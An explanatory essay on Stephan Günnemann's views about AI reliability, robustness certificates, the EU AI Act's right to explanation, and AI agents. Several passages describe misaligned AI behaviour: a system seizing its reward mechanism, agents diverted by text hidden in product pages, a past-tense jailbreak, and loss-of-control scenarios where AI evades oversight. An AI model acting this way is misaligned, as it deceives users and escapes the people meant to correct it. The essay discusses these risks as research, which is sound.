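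Imperfect explanations can still help developers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used maps of the most influential pixels to discover that an image classifier recognized horses partly by a source tag in the corner of the photographs. Developers can test such an explanation by removing the tag, so explanations don't have to be right every time. Günnemann's point that people may lack the expertise to understand an algorithm applies better to patients and other users than to its developers.

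### The EU's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organization that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right doesn't depend on whether anyone can check the decision, and it doesn't require an account of the model's internal calculations.

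The right covers most of the systems in Annex III of the Act, in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. In 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for these systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the delay concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86, which grants the right, is in Chapter IX, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions outside the delay began to apply on August 2, 2026. The right therefore formally exists already, but Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections, so people can probably make little use of the right before December 2027.

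Software that diagnoses patients usually counts as a medical device and falls under Annex I of the EU AI Act. The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover Annex I, so a rejected job applicant may have that right when a patient with an AI-generated diagnosis does not, even though Günnemann considers explanations important for diagnosis.

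## Practical use, AI agents and the debate about AI risk

In a February 2024 interview with TUM, Günnemann said that Germany and Europe are internationally strong in AI for fields where reliability matters, such as autonomous driving and medicine. He said an AI system's decisions in those fields have to be "truly correct", unlike with language models such as ChatGPT. He concluded that the technology needs much more development before people can use it in practice.

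Some arithmetic shows how demanding this is for driving. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is a little generous. If failures occur at random at a rate of r per mile, then

P(no failure in n miles) = e^(−rn).

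A car that fails once every million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million-mile test without a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate per mile is below r, engineers need about 3/r miles without a failure. That is three million miles to show a rate below one failure per million miles, and 300 million to show a rate below one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The calculation also assumes that driving conditions stay the same, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

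Günnemann's contrast with chatbots was reasonable for someone who used ChatGPT to draft a letter and read it before sending it, but it is weaker now. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. According to a summary of the review by the legal blog Inside Privacy, these systems may still invent information, write flawed code and give misleading medical advice, and no combination of current methods eliminates such failures. This doesn't show how common the failures are. But a person who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together is using it for medicine, even if its developer didn't intend that use.

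Errors matter even more when language models act for their users, because the errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task without a mistake only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), assuming that mistakes are independent and the agent corrects none of them. According to the same summary, people also have less chance to intervene before an agent's failure does harm. How much correct decisions matter depends on what people do with the output, so Günnemann's standard for driving and medicine now applies to many uses of language models too.

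### Europe's strengths and its shortage of risk capital

Günnemann told TUM that Germany and Europe were excellent at research but needed to catch up in turning it into real-world applications. He attributed the shortage of startups largely to the investment culture. He said, without giving figures, that Europeans put less venture capital into very young, risky companies than Americans did.

If Günnemann is right about both Europe's strengths and its weakness, Europe is strongest in the fields where its shortage of risk capital does the most damage. Products for driving and medicine need years of testing before they earn money, and startups depend most on outside capital during those years.

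He also had a personal stake in the subject, having co-founded Pruna AI in 2023. The biographical notes below the interview list his academic posts but not the company. Its 2024 investment came from EQT Ventures, Daphni, Motier and Kima (Doll 2024), all of them European funds, but one modest round is little evidence about European capital in general. Pruna AI is an example of the transfer from research to business that Günnemann called for. Charpentier told Munich Startup (2024) that the idea came from the shortage of computing power he kept encountering during his doctorate. But the company sells efficiency, so its success wouldn't show that Europe can bring highly reliable AI to market.

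### Reasoning, planning and "true intelligence"

TUM also mentioned new systems that turn text into video and asked whether AI was on its way to general intelligence. Günnemann called the latest results of generative AI very impressive but said it was "too soon to speak of true intelligence". He said deductive reasoning and planning, in particular, were "not yet fully covered by these methods". He mentioned a major debate about whether existing methods could ever produce true intelligence, but didn't take a side. He didn't define true intelligence, and had said earlier in the interview that intelligence is difficult to define.

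AI has since proved major open theorems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that square-grid arrangements were essentially the best possible. The model found an infinite family of better ones, and outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to OpenAI. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to the standard of a top journal.

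More results followed within months. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes an August batch that included new lower bounds on circuit size and a result on a problem he had worked on for a couple of years in graduate school. He writes that this batch affected him more than earlier announcements had, because he cares deeply about the answers.

Günnemann's doubt about deductive reasoning fit the systems of early 2024 but not current ones. His question about methods is harder to settle. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it compute intermediate steps before it answers. Whether these techniques are new methods or extensions of old ones is partly a matter of definition.

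The proofs are much weaker evidence of reliability. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker can discard the failures. Success in mathematics therefore depends on a system's best attempt, whereas driving and medicine also depend on its worst, since a self-driving car can't undo a failed left turn. The same system's best and worst attempts can differ greatly, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading models excel at some difficult tasks while failing at simpler ones.

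### AI agents and who decides

In 2025, Christian Sachsinger interviewed Günnemann about AI agents for the broadcaster BR after a large Japanese company announced that AI would take over its programming tasks. MCML's *Stephan Günnemann Featured in BR24* (2025) identifies the company as SoftBank. In TUM's *Stephan Günnemann in a BR interview on AI agents*, MDSI quotes him, in translation, as saying that the most important thing about an agent is "that it can act autonomously". MDSI adds in its own words that an agent needs a clear goal and then plans and carries out the steps to reach it, whereas an assistant such as ChatGPT only provides information.

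The definition still works, but it no longer separates products as clearly. ChatGPT now has agent functions, so it can carry out tasks for its user as well as answer questions.

In the interview, Günnemann also discussed whether agents could replace people in fields such as law and management. He said he believed that "it will not be the agent who makes the decision", but a human being with the agent's support. He didn't say that the law or companies should require this. MDSI also reports that he does not "yet" expect agents to act alone in these fields. MCML summarizes his view more broadly, writing that people will likely remain the final decision-makers.

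Günnemann expects people to stay in charge of important decisions, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The longer an agent works alone, the more choices it makes without anyone checking them. But current methods cannot eliminate some failures, which gives companies a strong reason to keep a person in charge. Neither finding shows who makes the decisions in law or management in practice.

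When an AI agent makes a purchase, it is hard to say whether the person or the agent made the decision. A user who tells an agent to buy printer ink for less than 30 euros chooses the goal and the price limit, while the agent chooses the seller and pays. This is consistent with Günnemann's prediction if he meant only that people will set the goals. If he meant that people will approve each important step, an agent that pays without asking first would be a counterexample, though not in the fields he was discussing.

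Human approval can also become a formality. A manager who has to review 300 of an agent's proposals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. To make real decisions, the manager needs fewer proposals or a good way to pick out the doubtful ones, and uncertainty estimates would help with the latter. The manager may also need to know the agent's reasons, as Günnemann said of diagnoses in clinical practice.

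### Why a robust agent can pursue the wrong goal

Alignment concerns whether an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. For example, a parent asks a shopping agent for a good child car seat. The developer has trained the agent to find low prices, so it picks the cheapest seat, which has no safety approval. A robustness certificate might prove that the agent would still choose this unapproved seat however a seller altered up to five words in a product description.

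Let f(x) be the agent's action in situation x, Φ(x) the set of permitted perturbations of x, and A(x) the set of actions that the user would accept. The certificate proves that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in Φ(x),

whereas alignment requires

f(x) ∈ A(x) for every situation x that the agent may meet.

A robustness certificate doesn't take into account which actions the user would accept, so it can't establish alignment. Certified accuracy solves this problem for classifiers, but it requires a list of right answers, and nobody can list every acceptable action for an open-ended task. Users may not even know what they would accept until they see it. Robustness is still useful to an aligned agent, because without it a seller could hide text in a product page that diverts the agent from the user's request.

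relAI's four areas do not list alignment separately, though it could come under safety.

### Proofs about effects on the world

Dalrymple and colleagues, in a paper Günnemann did not co-write, also want proofs, but about what an AI system does to the world. They describe two ways a goal can go wrong. Developers may specify a goal that differs from what they meant. Even if they specify it correctly, the system may learn another one, such as taking control of the mechanism that delivers its reward instead of doing what people want.

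Their proposal has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the car seat, the specification could forbid buying unapproved products, and the world model would include the list of approved seats and the consequences of placing an order. Günnemann's certificates cover only the relation between inputs and outputs, which is all a proof can cover without a world model, according to the paper.

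The wider proof is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound: if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proven safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error of one in a thousand per step, the bound is 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Günnemann's certificates avoid this loss because they cover only the model's own calculations. Researchers have also computed them for small but real graph neural networks. For general-purpose AI, Dalrymple and colleagues present a research program with many unsolved parts. They acknowledge, for example, that "harmful" advice from a chatbot would be hard to define formally.

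They reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This only partly answers the objection, because such a system might contain an accurate model that no person could read, and a proof based on a model nobody can check would give little assurance. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Günnemann's certificates similarly specify exactly which perturbations they cover.

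### The 2025 position paper on language models

Günnemann and six co-authors connect robustness with alignment in the position paper *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025). They define adversarial alignment as an aligned model's ability to keep to its intended training objective when its input is perturbed. They fear that research on it will repeat an old failure. More than 50 published defenses for earlier kinds of models failed when researchers designed attacks specifically against them. Language models are so expensive to run that such checks by outsiders may be rare this time.

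Schwinn and colleagues describe robustness as a quantity that researchers can bound from both sides. If δ* is the largest change in a model's output that any permitted perturbation can cause, then

change found by an attack ≤ δ* ≤ limit proven by a certificate.

Suppose an attack changes 30 of a model's 100 answers and certificates prove that 20 others can't be changed. The number of vulnerable answers is then between 30 and 80. This range is especially wide for language models, because certificates don't scale to their size and automated attacks often do worse than people who try to trick a model by hand.

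It is also unclear what counts as a successful attack. Some tests treat copying protected text as a security failure, but some models copy such text without being attacked because their developers never trained them not to. A poor score may therefore reflect a developer's choice about alignment rather than a lack of robustness. Many tests also use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that these judges are often only slightly better than random guessing.

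They recommend that researchers also study smaller problems with clear outcomes. One test could measure whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. For another test, developers would train a model to reveal a secret key only after a particular hidden input. Researchers could tell whether an attack had obtained the key without needing a judge, and they would know in advance that success was possible. They also ask for public leaderboards and for companies to keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers.

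Schwinn and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own proposal: a model that keeps its key secret could still have other weaknesses. For example, people, rather than automated attacks, discovered that simply putting a harmful request in the past tense got around the safeguards of most leading models. The simpler tests are therefore better for comparing attacks and defenses than for deciding whether a product is safe, and the paper presents them as an addition to realistic testing.

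The paper's closing statement is more pessimistic than Günnemann's early case for guarantees. It concludes that technical means alone are unlikely, for now, to solve the robustness problem completely, so people need to know the models' limits to avoid deploying them irresponsibly in critical applications. This extends to language models the caution he expressed in 2024 about driving and medicine.

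### His place in the risk debate

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. They cover reliability and loss of control in separate sections under malfunctions. Most of Günnemann's work concerns reliability and deliberate attacks. Two of his co-authors on the position paper contributed to the report, Stephen Casper as a writer and Leo Schwinn as a reviewer.

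Loss of control refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. According to Inside Privacy, the report says this could happen if systems learned to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. In February 2026, the report judged that systems could not yet do this well enough to cause a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to show when or how they might, as Computer Weekly reported. Developers have released much more capable models since then. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, found such scenarios only weakly plausible but recommended continued monitoring as models become more autonomous.

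A robustness certificate would do little against a system that evaded oversight to pursue its own goal, because this could happen without anyone tampering with the system's input. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates defining a system's purpose from verifying that the system works as specified. Günnemann's certificates contribute to verification, but much of the argument about loss of control is about whether anyone can specify the right purpose and get a system to adopt it.

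Neither the questions nor the answers in the 2024 TUM interview mention human extinction, a pause in AI development or regulation. In a footnote to the position paper, Schwinn and colleagues write that they do not intend to take a political stance on the risks of language models or to criticize the role of industry. Neither text supports attributing a position on these issues to Günnemann.
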